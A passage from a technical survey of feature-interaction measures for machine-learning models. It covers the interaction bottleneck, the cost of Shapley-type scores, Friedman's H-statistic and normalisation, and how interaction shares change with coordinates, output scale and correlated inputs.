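*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* uses these quantities to compare the strength of interactions at different background sizes. For each m, it averages the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over all pairs and inputs, then divides by the mean of these averages over all m. A value of 1 means average strength for that network. Because each network is scaled by its own mean, the results cannot show whether one network has stronger interactions than another.

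The measured interaction strength was high when the background contained less than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the features, and low near one half. This U-shape appeared in convolutional networks and transformers for images, language models such as BERT, networks for three-dimensional shapes and networks for tabular data. It was present by the tenth round of training and persisted to the end.

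The paper's explanation is that there are many more backgrounds of middling size. The number of backgrounds of size m is C(d − 2, m), which is largest when m is about half of d. If the training signals from different backgrounds point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel when averaged. Under this assumption, the paper derives a learning strength proportional to

(d − m − 1) / √C(d − 2, m)

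The measured and theoretical curves are similar only after the paper replaces d in the formula with a much smaller effective number of features. With d = 50, the theoretical strength at m = 24 would be about a ten-millionth of the strength at m = 0.

Cancellation also affects the measurement, because I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages signed values before taking the absolute value. If v(S) were an independent random number for every set S, mixed differences would be equally large, on average, on backgrounds of every size. But with 12 features there are 252 backgrounds of size 5 and only one of size 0, so averaging would make the measured strength at size 5 about a sixteenth of that at size 0. The measured strengths would form a U-shape even though the function had learned nothing. Real networks are not random tables, so this does not show that the bottleneck is an artefact. Taking absolute values before averaging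 over backgrounds would show how much of the dip is due to cancellation.

The paper also describes networks trained with an extra loss that encourages or suppresses interactions at chosen background sizes. The table shows results for VGG-16, an image classifier, on Tiny-ImageNet, and for a network called MLP-8 on census data. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Training | VGG-16 training loss | VGG-16 loss gap | MLP-8 accuracy under attack |
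|---|---|---|---|
| Large backgrounds suppressed | 0.226 | 1.75 | 44.65% |
| Normal | 0.006 | 2.98 | 39.33% |
| Small backgrounds suppressed | 0.011 | 3.35 | 2.02% |

Networks that relied less on large backgrounds fitted the training data less closely, but they had a smaller loss gap and were harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. The paper attributes these differences to the interactions. However, the extra loss also trains the network on partly masked inputs, which could affect robustness in other ways.

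### The cost of exact scores and some shortcuts

Computing any of these averages exactly takes up to 2ᵈ runs of the network, although the same runs can be used for every pair of features. That is 32,768 runs for a 15-word text and more than a billion for 30 words.

One shortcut is to explain fewer features. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues first use Integrated Gradients to pick a small set of influential words, then compute exact scores within that set. This can discard the features of a pure interaction. For example, when both features of XOR are on, their Integrated Gradients scores are zero.

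ArchDetect instead uses only two backgrounds per pair, which takes d² + d + 2 runs, or 242 for 15 words. Tsang and colleagues justify this by assuming that words do not form special combinations with the blank tokens that replace missing words. The method can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other features are present and others are absent.

Sampling covers backgrounds of every size. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03.

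| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| All sets | 32,768 | 131,072 |

Part of Faith-Shap's advantage may come from how Tsai and colleagues estimated its scores. They used regression with a penalty that pulls small scores towards zero, but estimated the other indices by sampling random orders without a penalty.

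A more recent method, TN-SHAP, does most of its computation on a surrogate model. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a compact model that is linear in each transformed feature when the others are fixed. This structure lets them sum a pair's mixed differences over all backgrounds at once, with the difference for each background of size m multiplied by tᵐ. The sum is a polynomial in t, so evaluating it at d − 1 values of t and solving a set of linear equations gives the total for each background size. This takes 4(d − 1) surrogate evaluations per pair. The indices above differ only in how they weight sizes, so all of their pair scores can be computed from the same totals, as can the multi-order interactions.

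On standard tabular datasets, Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method, at comparable accuracy. Fitting the surrogate takes additional computation, which they spread over groups of similar inputs. The scores are exact for the surrogate. If its output is within ε of the network's for every set of kept features, a pair's Shapley interaction score is off by at most 4ε. Checking every set would again take 2ᵈ runs, so in practice one can only estimate ε from a sample of sets.

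## Absolute and normalised measures can disagree

An absolute measure gives the size of an interaction, in units of the output or those units squared. A normalised measure divides an absolute measure by some total, to give the share of an effect that the interaction makes up. One can be high when the other is low, because a large interaction can be a small part of an even larger effect, and a tiny interaction can make up most of a tiny effect.

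The measures covered so far differ in what they compute and what, if anything, they divide it by:

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed difference | Departure from additivity at four points | None |
| Variance of a pair's interaction | Variance of the pair term | None |
| Crossed derivative-based measure | Mean square of the mixed derivative | None |
| Integrated Hessians, Shapley-type pair scores | Interaction at one input | None |
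| Total sensitivity | Variance each feature is involved in, summed over features | None |
| Interaction share | Variance of all terms of order 2 or higher | Output variance |
| Total minus first-order index | Variance of one feature's interactions | Output variance |
| Mean dimension | Total sensitivity | Output variance |
| Strength at one background size | Average absolute interaction at that size | Mean of these averages over all sizes |

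Total sensitivity and mean dimension include main effects, so they do not measure interactions alone. Most normalised measures divide by a quantity that describes the whole network. Friedman's H-statistic, which measures the interaction between a pair of features, instead divides by the pair's joint effect, so it is the clearest case of absolute and normalised measures disagreeing.

### Friedman's H-statistic

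In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu build the H-statistic from partial dependence. The partial dependence of a model on some features is its average output when we fix those features and let the others vary as they do in the data. We estimate it for x₁ = a and x₂ = b by overwriting x₁ and x₂ with these values in every row of a dataset, running the model on all the rows and averaging the outputs.

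Let F₁₂(x₁, x₂) be the partial dependence on both features, and F₁(x₁) and F₂(x₂) the partial dependence on each one, all shifted to have a mean of zero. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, F₁₂ = F₁ + F₂. The H-statistic measures the departure from this:

H₁₂² = Σ [F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂]² / Σ F₁₂²

where both sums run over the rows of the data. Some publications report H and others H², so the same interaction can appear as 0.5 or 0.25.

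When the features are independent, partial dependence is the same average that the variance decomposition uses. F₁ and F₂ are then the main effects, and F₁₂ is their sum plus the pair term. The main effects cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator. Since the three terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

H₁₂² = V₁₂ / (V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the main effects and V₁₂ is the variance of the interaction. In the running example, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, this gives 1/(4 + 1 + 1) = 1/6. That equals the interaction share only because the example has no other features.

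Friedman and Popescu define a similar statistic for one feature's interactions with all the others, but divide it by the variance of the whole output. For independent features, this statistic equals the total index minus the first-order index. The R package hstats includes a version for the whole model, which equals the interaction share.

With n rows, estimating F₁₂ at every row takes n² runs of the model, so most software uses a sample of the rows. By default, hstats uses at most 500 rows, or 250,000 runs per pair of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that sampling can make the estimates unstable.

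### A reversal

Consider this function of four independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

f = 8x₁ + 6x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 0.08x₃ + 0.06x₄ + 0.1x₃x₄

| Pair | Variance of main effects | Variance of interaction | Mixed difference | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 100 | 4 | 8 | 0.04 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The interaction between x₃ and x₄ is 13 times as strong as the one between x₁ and x₂ when measured by H², but 400 times weaker when measured by variance.

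The absolute measure is more informative if we want to approximate f with an additive function, because it reflects the size of the errors. Leaving out x₁x₂ causes errors of 2, while leaving out x₃x₄ causes errors of only 0.1. H² is more informative if we want to describe what each feature does. Raising x₁ from −1 to +1 adds 20 or 12 to the output, depending on x₂, so we can say that x₁ raises the output. Raising x₃ by the same amount adds 0.36 when x₄ is +1 but subtracts 0.04 when x₄ is −1, so we can't say whether x₃ raises or lowers the output without knowing x₄.

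### Irrelevant features at the top of the ranking

A standard test function, which Jerome Friedman published in 1991, shows the same reversal in fitted models:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + ε

The ten features are independent, each uniform between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise. Features x₆ to x₁₀ have no effect, and the only interaction is between x₁ and x₂.

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to data from this function. To their surprise, H was highest for x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, although none of these four features affects y. H did not pick out the pair x₁ and x₂.

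This happens partly because most of the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is additive, even though they appear in the formula only inside the sine. The sine term has a variance of 11.2, of which the main effects account for 9.4, so the true H² is only about 0.16. A model fitted to noisy data also responds slightly to irrelevant features such as x₈ and x₉. Suppose their main effects and their interaction each had a variance of 0.0001. Their H² would be ⅓, twice the true value for x₁ and x₂, although their interaction would have only about 1/18,000 of the variance.

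As a safeguard, Friedman and Popescu had recommended computing H only for features that matter to the model overall. In their simulation, 92 of the 100 features were irrelevant, and none of these had more than 5% of the importance of the relevant ones. But the importance score must include interactions, because a score based on main effects alone would discard both features of XOR.

Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, remove the denominator instead:

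√( (1/n) Σ [F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂]² )

This unnormalised H has the same units as the output. For the test function, its true value is about 1.3 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for every other pair. Inglis and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 1,000 simulated observations. Both versions of H detected the interaction between x₁ and x₂, but the normalised one also gave high values to many pairs of irrelevant features. Removing the denominator eliminated most of these false positives.

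Correlated features still caused a spurious interaction. Inglis and colleagues replaced x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, which has a correlation of about 0.92 with x₄. The unnormalised H then showed a moderate interaction between x₄ and the new x₅, although the formula is additive in them. Partial dependence combines high values of one feature with low values of the other, which rarely occur together in the data. A forest's predictions for such combinations come from whatever training examples share the same branches, and these predictions need not be additive. Changing the denominator cannot fix this, because the error is in the numerator.

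The same thing probably happened with real data on 777 US colleges. In a random forest that predicted how many new students would enrol, the unnormalised H was high for every pair of three features: the numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates. These features are highly correlated, and their joint partial dependence plots looked linear, so Inglis and colleagues think the interactions are probably spurious.

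### Changing H without changing the interaction

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, prove that H depends on main effects through its denominator. They then test the consequences on a function whose interactions are known:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

The features are uniform between −1 and 1. At first, x₂ interacts equally strongly with x₁ and x₃. The table gives the exact values of H² for independent features before and after the coefficients change.

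| Coefficients | Interaction variance, x₁ and x₂ | Interaction variance, x₂ and x₃ | H², x₁ and x₂ | H², x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 for x₁ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 for all main effects, 2 for x₁x₂ | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.985 | 0.943 |

In the second row, only a main effect has changed, but H² makes x₂ appear to interact more strongly with x₁ than with x₃. In the third row, one interaction has four times the variance of the other, but both values of H² are close to 1. When main effects are small, H² barely distinguishes a strong interaction from a weaker one because it is already close to 1 for both. Herbinger and colleagues found the same errors in 30 simulated datasets, even though they fitted a linear model with exactly the right terms.

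A large main effect can also hide an interaction. In a more complex simulation with a strong main effect of x₁, H usually failed to detect the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in one type of model. Herbinger and colleagues think the main effect is a possible reason.

A measure without a denominator can still depend on main effects. Greenwell and colleagues' index, for example, takes the standard deviation of the partial dependence on x₁ at each fixed value of x₂, then measures how much these standard deviations vary. It does the same with the features swapped and averages the two results. On Friedman's test function, the index correctly ranked the interaction between x₁ and x₂ first. But if x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, the index is zero for the pure interaction x₁x₂, because the output varies equally widely with x₁ at both values of x₂, only in opposite directions. In the running example, the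 main effects make the spread unequal, so the index is positive. This explains why Greenwell's index fell while H rose when Herbinger and colleagues reduced the main effect of x₁.

Herbinger and colleagues also construct an index from SHAP interaction values, which are Shapley interaction scores for individual predictions. They add up the absolute scores of a pair over many predictions. Because they find this total hard to interpret, they divide it by the sum of the totals for all pairs that include the feature of interest:

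relative index of x₁ with x₂ = I₁₂ / (I₁₂ + I₁₃ + … + I₁ₙ)

where I₁₂ is the total for x₁ and x₂. Main effects appear in neither part of this fraction, so changing them does not change the index. But the index does not measure how much of the response comes from interactions. In 100x₁ + 0.001x₁x₂, it is 1 for x₁ with x₂, because x₁ has no other interactions. It can also depend on which feature comes first. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, with independent features that are each +1 or −1, the index is 1 for x₁ with x₂ but ½ for x₂ with x₁.

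When Herbinger and colleagues gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of about 0.9, H fell for that pair and the SHAP-based index rose. H fell because the two main effects tended to push the output in the same direction, which increased its denominator. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, H² is 1/16 instead of 1/7.

The main method in *REPID* ranked the interactions correctly in all these tests. It draws a curve for each row of the data, showing how the prediction changes with one feature, and splits the rows into groups with similarly shaped curves. Another feature's score is the fraction of the variation between curves that is removed by splitting on that feature. In a model of survival on the Titanic, splitting on sex removed 28% of the variation in the effect of age. This percentage is a share of the interaction, not of the whole effect of age, so it also doesn't measure how large the interaction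 is.

### What normalisation is good for

Rescaling the output does not change a normalised measure. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) points out that H stays the same if its numerator and denominator are both halved. A model of house prices therefore has the same H² whether it predicts in dollars or in thousands of dollars, but its interaction variance is a million times larger in dollars.

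Normalising makes it possible to compare models with different outputs, or different layers of a network. The numbers inside a network have no natural unit, so an absolute measure could be higher in one layer than in another just because the numbers there are larger. The same problem arises when one network changes during training. If all of a classifier's scores grow tenfold, the variance of every interaction grows a hundredfold, even though each input's highest-scoring class stays the same.

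Normalised values also have reference points that readers can interpret without knowing the units. For independent features, an H² of 0 means that the pair's joint effect is additive, and 1 means that it consists entirely of interaction. An absolute measure is also 0 when the joint effect is additive, but it has no upper reference point.

Values of H² between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, note that it is unclear which values are high or low, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* adds that no statistical test for H works with every type of model. Friedman and Popescu do describe a way to find out which values arise by chance. They fit an additive model and shuffle its errors among the rows to create many artificial datasets without interactions, then train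 the full model on each dataset and compute H. This would help with irrelevant pairs such as x₈ and x₉, because their H would often be high in the artificial data too, but retraining a large network many times is impractical.

Absolute measures can be compared across models without normalising if the models predict the same quantity in the same units. Inglis and colleagues used the unnormalised H to compare a random forest with a nearest-neighbour model on the college data, and found many more interactions of moderate strength in the nearest-neighbour model. The comparison is a valid description of the two models, although the nearest-neighbour model predicted much less accurately.

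Units can also make a value easier to judge. In a model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues measured interactions in log-odds and focused on pairs with an unnormalised H above 0.08, a cut-off they chose after looking at the distribution of values. An interaction of 0.08 in log-odds multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 1.08. One of the pairs above the cut-off had a flat partial dependence plot with no visible interaction.

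### Which total to divide by

The function from the reversal example shows how much normalised measures depend on the denominator. Each row of this table divides the same two interaction variances, 4 and 0.01, by a different total.

| Denominator | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the pair's joint effect (H²) | 0.038 | 0.5 |
| Variance of all terms that involve the first feature | 0.059 | 0.61 |
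| Variance of the first feature's interactions | 1 | 1 |
| Output variance | 0.038 | 0.0001 |

The output variance is the only denominator here that is the same for every pair, so it is the only one that always preserves the absolute ranking. Friedman and Popescu recommend it for finding the most influential interactions. They keep the pair's own variance for readers who also want to find interactions that are clearly present but have little influence on the model.

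The hstats documentation page *Pairwise Interaction Strength* also warns that H² is difficult to compare between pairs, and suggests the unnormalised version. It also suggests first finding the features with the strongest interactions overall, using the statistic that divides by the output variance, and then examining pairs only among those features. An example in the documentation applies this to a model of about 14,000 house sales in Miami. Interactions account for about 10% of the variance of the predicted log price. The pair of house age and distance to the ocean stands out on both the normalised and unnormalised measures, and age has less effect near the ocean. The two measures agree here because both features already have strong interactions relative to the whole model.

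A drawback of dividing by the output variance is that a large main effect of another feature makes the interaction's share small. In the earlier example, 10x₁ + x₂x₃, the interaction's share is only 1/101, but its H² is 1 because H² excludes the other features' effects.

### Values above 1 and denominators near zero

Several sources, including *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, give the range of H as 0 to 1. This is right for independent features, because the interaction's variance is then part of the denominator. It can fail for dependent ones. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 in 80% of rows and 0 in the rest, and always equal each other. Let

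f = 5x₁x₂ − 3x₁ − 3x₂

In the data, the output is 0 when both features are 0 and −1 when both are 1, so turning both on lowers the output by 1. But partial dependence varies each feature separately. Turning on x₁ changes the average output by 5 × 0.8 − 3 = +1, and so does turning on x₂. These two effects add up to a rise of 2, which differs from the actual change of −1 by 3. Before squaring, the changes in the numerator are therefore three times as large as those in the denominator, so H² is 9.

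Such a value cannot be read as a fraction. It arises because F₁ and F₂ average over combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. The hstats documentation gives the same explanation for values above 1 in its whole-model statistic. The problem can also be present when the value is below 1, because dependence between features can lower H² as well as raise it.

If the denominator is zero, software needs a rule for what to report. hstats replaces 0/0 with 0, whereas h2o, a machine-learning package, returns "not a number" when weak main effects and rounding errors make the computation fail. A reader could take hstats's 0 to mean that the features do not interact, which may be false. For example, the numerator and denominator are both zero for x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃, because the interaction averages to zero over x₃.

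Fitted models more often have denominators that are small but not zero, which neither rule covers. In the example of x₈ and x₉ above, the pair's joint effect has a variance of 0.0003, which is large enough to divide by without numerical trouble. One could report H² only when the denominator reaches some cut-off. A fixed cut-off depends on the units, so a fraction of the output variance, such as 0.1%, would be better. For the formula in Friedman's test, which has a variance of about 24 without the noise, this would exclude pairs with a joint variance below 0.024 but still allow H² for x₁ and x₂, whose joint variance is 11.2.

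### Reporting enough to answer both questions

Any two of the numerator, the denominator and their ratio are enough to calculate the third. If a paper reports an H² of 0.5 and an unnormalised H of 0.1, the interaction has a variance of 0.01 and the pair's joint effect has a variance of 0.02. If the paper also reports the output variance, readers can calculate the interaction's share of the whole model's variance.

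Published results often include only the ratio. Bahr and colleagues, for example, define both the variance from each interaction and its share of the total, but their tables list only shares. The share for brightness and rotation in the emblem classifier is 0.403, which is compatible with either a small or a large effect on the predicted probability. If the log-odds had a variance of 0.01, an interaction of typical size would move a probability of 50% by less than 2 percentage points, but if the variance were 4, it would move the same probability to 78%.

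As with the mean dimension, the interaction share can change because the variance of the interactions changes or because the variance of the main effects does. If a network's main effects have a variance of 4 and its interactions a variance of 1, the share is 0.2. It doubles to 0.4 if the interaction variance grows to 2.67 or if the main-effect variance falls to 1.5.

Readers can interpret the variances only if they know the reference distribution and which output the variances describe, such as a probability or log-odds. For estimates based on partial dependence, they also need to know the number of rows in the sample, any strong correlations between the features, and the rule for handling small denominators.

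## How the answer changes with coordinates, output scale and input distribution

The interaction share depends on the function, the features that describe the input, the scale of the output and the distribution of the inputs. Changing any of the last three can make a pure interaction additive or nearly additive.

### Rotating the features

Let f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. For any value of x₁, the average of f over x₂ is zero, so neither feature has a main effect and the interaction share is 1. Now describe the same inputs by

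u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new features are also independent and standard normal, and

x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2

This is additive in u and v, so the interaction share is 0, although the function and its inputs are the same as before. Each main effect has a variance of ½.

A suitable rotation of the coordinates removes the interactions from any quadratic function, because its Hessian is the same everywhere and a rotation can make all the off-diagonal entries zero. If the Hessian varies, usually no single rotation works at every point. For example, the Hessian of x₁x₂x₃ has a nonzero entry for x₁ and x₂ at (0, 0, 1) and for x₂ and x₃ at (1, 0, 0), and no single rotation removes both interactions.

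A nonlinear change of features can remove every interaction, since any function becomes additive if its own output is one of the features. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a less artificial example, using house prices in California. Longitude and latitude helped to predict prices mostly through interactions, because specifying a location requires both, while proximity to the ocean was useful by itself. If prices depended only on distance from the coast, they would show a main effect when that distance is a feature, but an interaction when the features are longitude and latitude.

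How categories are encoded also matters. Suppose a function is 1 for blood types A and B and 0 for AB and O. This is a main effect if blood type is one feature, but it becomes XOR if the A and B antigens are two on/off features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* warns of such "fictitious interactions" when each category becomes a separate on/off feature. SAE directions are also a choice of coordinates, and an experiment described below rotates them.

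### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

Taking logarithms turns a product of positive factors into a sum. If a garden multiplies the price of any house by 1.1, the garden interacts with floor area in a model of prices but not in a model of log prices.

Classifiers offer a similar choice. Suppose that two on/off features each add 2 to the log-odds of some class, starting from −4.

| Features on | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
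|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| Either one | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | 0.28 | −0.46 |

The features do not interact in the log-odds, but they interact positively in the probability and negatively in the log-probability. When the probability is small, its logarithm nearly equals the log-odds, so if the log-odds started at −8 instead of −4, the mixed difference of the log-probability would be only −0.01.

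With more than two classes, softmax computes the probabilities from the class scores, or logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network could have an interaction term such as x₁x₂ in every logit without affecting its predictions. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a term shared by every logit doesn't affect it. This makes it a good choice for studying how features affect the probability of one answer relative to another. Log-probabilities suit questions about training, since the usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Probabilities suit questions about consequences, such as the expected number of errors.

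The choice between logits and probabilities can matter a great deal in practice. In Hoyt and Owen's digit classifier, for example, the mean dimension rises after softmax. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* reports that the main effects of pixels account for 54% of the variance in another digit classifier's probability of a 3. Some of the remaining 46% may come from softmax, so we can't tell from this figure how strongly pixels interact in the logits.

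Rescaling the output cannot remove every interaction. An increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, never changes which of two outputs is larger. In the running example, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, raising x₂ increases the output when x₁ is +1 but has no effect when x₁ is −1. This remains true after any increasing transformation, so the features still interact. The same argument applies to XOR, where the direction of one feature's effect depends on the other feature.

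### Moving or narrowing the distribution

Now keep f = x₁x₂ and its features, but give both features a mean of 3 instead of 0. Writing each feature as 3 + zᵢ, where zᵢ is standard normal, gives

f = 9 + 3z₁ + 3z₂ + z₁z₂

The main effects, which were zero before, now each have a variance of 9, while the interaction still has a variance of 1, so the interaction share falls from 1 to 1/19. If each input has mean m and standard deviation s, the share is s²/(s² + 2m²). With m = 3, reducing s to 0.3 lowers it to 0.005. More generally, a smooth function is almost linear in a small enough region, so its interaction share approaches zero as the region shrinks around any point where the gradient is not zero.

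The same happens with more features. *ShapleyX* (Bennett, 2025) uses a test function that is the product of six independent factors, each with mean 1, and with standard deviations 1, 1, ½, ½, ¼ and ¼. The variance of each term is the product of the variances of the factors in it and the squared means of the others. This gives an interaction share of 0.57, which would fall to 0.095 if all the means were 3.

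### Why correlated inputs cause trouble

The variance decomposition relies on independent features. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) stresses that the decomposition's terms are generally not orthogonal when features have realistic correlations.

König and colleagues illustrate this with exam scores. In their first example, the score is 4x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a student did the homework and x₂ is 1 if the student studied for at least ten hours. Each feature is 1 for half the students, and the two are equal for 75% of them. The variance of the score is 12. Either feature alone explains 9 of this, because it also helps predict the other. The first-order indices are 9/12 = 0.75 each, so 1 minus their sum gives an "interaction share" of −0.5, even though the function is additive.

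In the second example, x₂ is 1 if the student attended a review session, and the score is 4x₁ + 2x₂. Students who did the homework (x₁ = 1) tend to skip the session, so x₁ equals x₂ for only 25% of students. The average score is then the same with and without the session, and x₂ has a first-order index of 0. The index of x₁ is 0.75, so interactions appear to account for the remaining 0.25, even though this function is also additive.

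Resampling one feature can also create inputs that never occurred in training, such as a house in the Pacific with the latitude of San Diego and the longitude of San Francisco. Such inputs probably caused the spurious interactions between features of US colleges. Drawing the new value only from cases with the same values for the other features would avoid this, but the gap between the total and first-order indices would no longer measure interactions. In the first exam example, the total index of x₁ would be 0.25, which is less than its first-order index of 0.75.

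### Generalised Hoeffding decompositions

One repair keeps a term for every subset of features but only requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. The pair term for x₁ and x₂ is then uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but the two main effects can correlate with each other.

*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that this decomposition is unique if, however the features are split into two groups, their joint density is always at least some fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' marginal densities. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) replaces this condition with two milder ones. No group of features may determine another, and the dependence between groups must stay below a limit.

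Each term contributes its variance plus its covariance with the other terms. In the first exam example, each main effect contributes 4 + 2 = 6, which accounts for the total variance of 12 and correctly leaves nothing for interactions. In the second, homework contributes 4 − 1 = 3 and the review session contributes 1 − 1 = 0, even though the session does affect the score. The variance and covariance are therefore more informative separately than as a sum. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) likewise cautions that the interpretation of such an index depends on how it splits into variance and covariance.

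The size of an interaction now depends on the correlation. For x₁x₂ with standard normal features and a correlation of r, König and colleagues' formulas give an interaction share of

((1 − r²)/(1 + r²))²

This is 1 when r = 0, 0.36 when r = 0.5 and 0.011 when r = 0.9. As the features become more alike, x₁x₂ becomes more like x₁² or x₂², so the decomposition assigns more of it to curved main effects.

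Il Idrissi and colleagues also propose a second split, which measures interactions as if the features were independent but kept their individual distributions. For x₁x₂, this gives an interaction share of 1 at every correlation. They recommend the first split when the dependence is inherent to the system under study. The second split separates interaction from dependence, but it requires running the model on combinations that may never occur. They note that the orthogonality rule behind the first split is a choice, and that another rule could give different terms.

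Computing these terms was difficult until recently. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs them from products of polynomials, each divided by the joint density of the features in it. Averaging over the data cancels this density, so the polynomials average to zero over each feature, as they would for independent, uniform features. The method then fits the coefficients by least squares.

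Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pair terms accounted for 88% to 99% of the output variance of neural networks on six tabular datasets. For three of the six networks, main effects alone accounted for 88% to 94%. However, their theory requires the input density to stay above some positive minimum throughout a box, so every combination of feature values in the box must be possible. They also have no theory yet of how accurate their estimates are.

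### Separating interaction from dependence

König and colleagues' DIP decomposition divides the variance that two groups of features predict together into standalone, interaction and dependence parts. The interaction is the difference between the full model and g, the best model that adds a function of one group to a function of the other. The variance of this difference is the interaction part. The standalone parts are the variances that each group predicts alone. The rest is the dependence part, which can be positive or negative.

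This table shows DIP applied to four of their examples, with x₁ and x₂ as the two groups. OR is 1 if at least one feature is 1.

| Function | Dependence between x₁ and x₂ | 1 minus the first-order indices | DIP interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ + 4x₂ | Equal in 75% of cases | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4x₁ + 2x₂ | Equal in 25% of cases | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 OR(x₁, x₂) − 1 | Equal in 75% of cases | −0.20 | 0.20 |
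| x₁ + x₂ + √6 x₁x₂ | Normal, correlation 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the interaction and dependence parts cancel exactly. The first-order indices are both ½, as they would be for x₁ + x₂ with independent features.

DIP also explained why residual sugar was one of the most important features for predicting wine quality, but mainly in combination with others. Sugar raises a wine's density, and the two features have opposite effects on quality, so each hides the other's effect unless the model has both. This can happen without an interaction, as in the example of the homework and the review session.

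DIP needs only three additional model fits, but it handles two groups of features at a time and describes what the data make predictable, not how a particular network works. Applying it to the network's output instead of the true outcome only partly solves the second problem. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂, where both features are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ignores a third feature, x₃, which equals x₁x₂ in 90% of cases. The generalised Hoeffding decomposition gives an interaction share of 1. DIP, with x₁ in one group and x₂ and x₃ in the other, gives 0.36 because x₃ can predict most of the output without an interaction. This value is correct for prediction but does not describe how the network computes its output.

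### Staying close to the data

Another approach is to change a feature only slightly, so that the inputs remain realistic. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of x₁ into intervals. For each row in an interval, it runs the model with x₁ at the upper and lower ends and the other features at their actual values. The difference between the two outputs, divided by the width of the interval, is the local effect of x₁. Accumulated local effects plots average these same differences. Herbinger and colleagues explain that such plots avoid the unrealistic combinations of feature values that affect partial dependence and the H-statistic.

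If x₁ does not interact with any other feature, its local effect at a given value of x₁ is the same whatever values the other features take. SAILS therefore fits an additive model that predicts the local effects in each interval of x₁ from the other features, and tests which of those features matter. The shapes of the fitted curves also show whether an interaction is linear in x₁ or a product of two single-feature functions.

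Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on functions of nine features, of which five interact with x₁ and three have no effect. They applied it to the true functions, with 1,000 samples and 30 repetitions.

| Setting | Detecting interactions | Recognising linear ones | Recognising products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only, independent features | Reliable | Perfect | Perfect |
| Pairs only, correlations up to 0.85 | Reliable | Perfect, with slightly lower scores | Worse, and impossible for one pair |
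| One three-way interaction added | Reliable | Almost unchanged | Much worse |
| Further three-way interactions added | Slightly worse | Worse | Much worse |

In the second setting, SAILS correctly found no interaction between x₁ and an irrelevant feature whose correlation with it was about 0.85.

SAILS analyses one feature's pairwise interactions and does not give an interaction share. It currently works only for models that predict a number, and its link to the variance decomposition is a conjecture. Its p-values are rough guides, because a model's outputs contain no random noise. In a model of electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, all six other features appeared to interact with solar radiation, with p-values from about 10⁻²⁵⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. These p-values do not show which interactions are large enough to matter.

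### Is the interaction share arbitrary?

One objection is that a reported share may reflect the analyst's choices more than the network, because the share for x₁x₂ can be anything from nearly 0 to 1, depending on the mean of the inputs, and every function is additive in some set of features.

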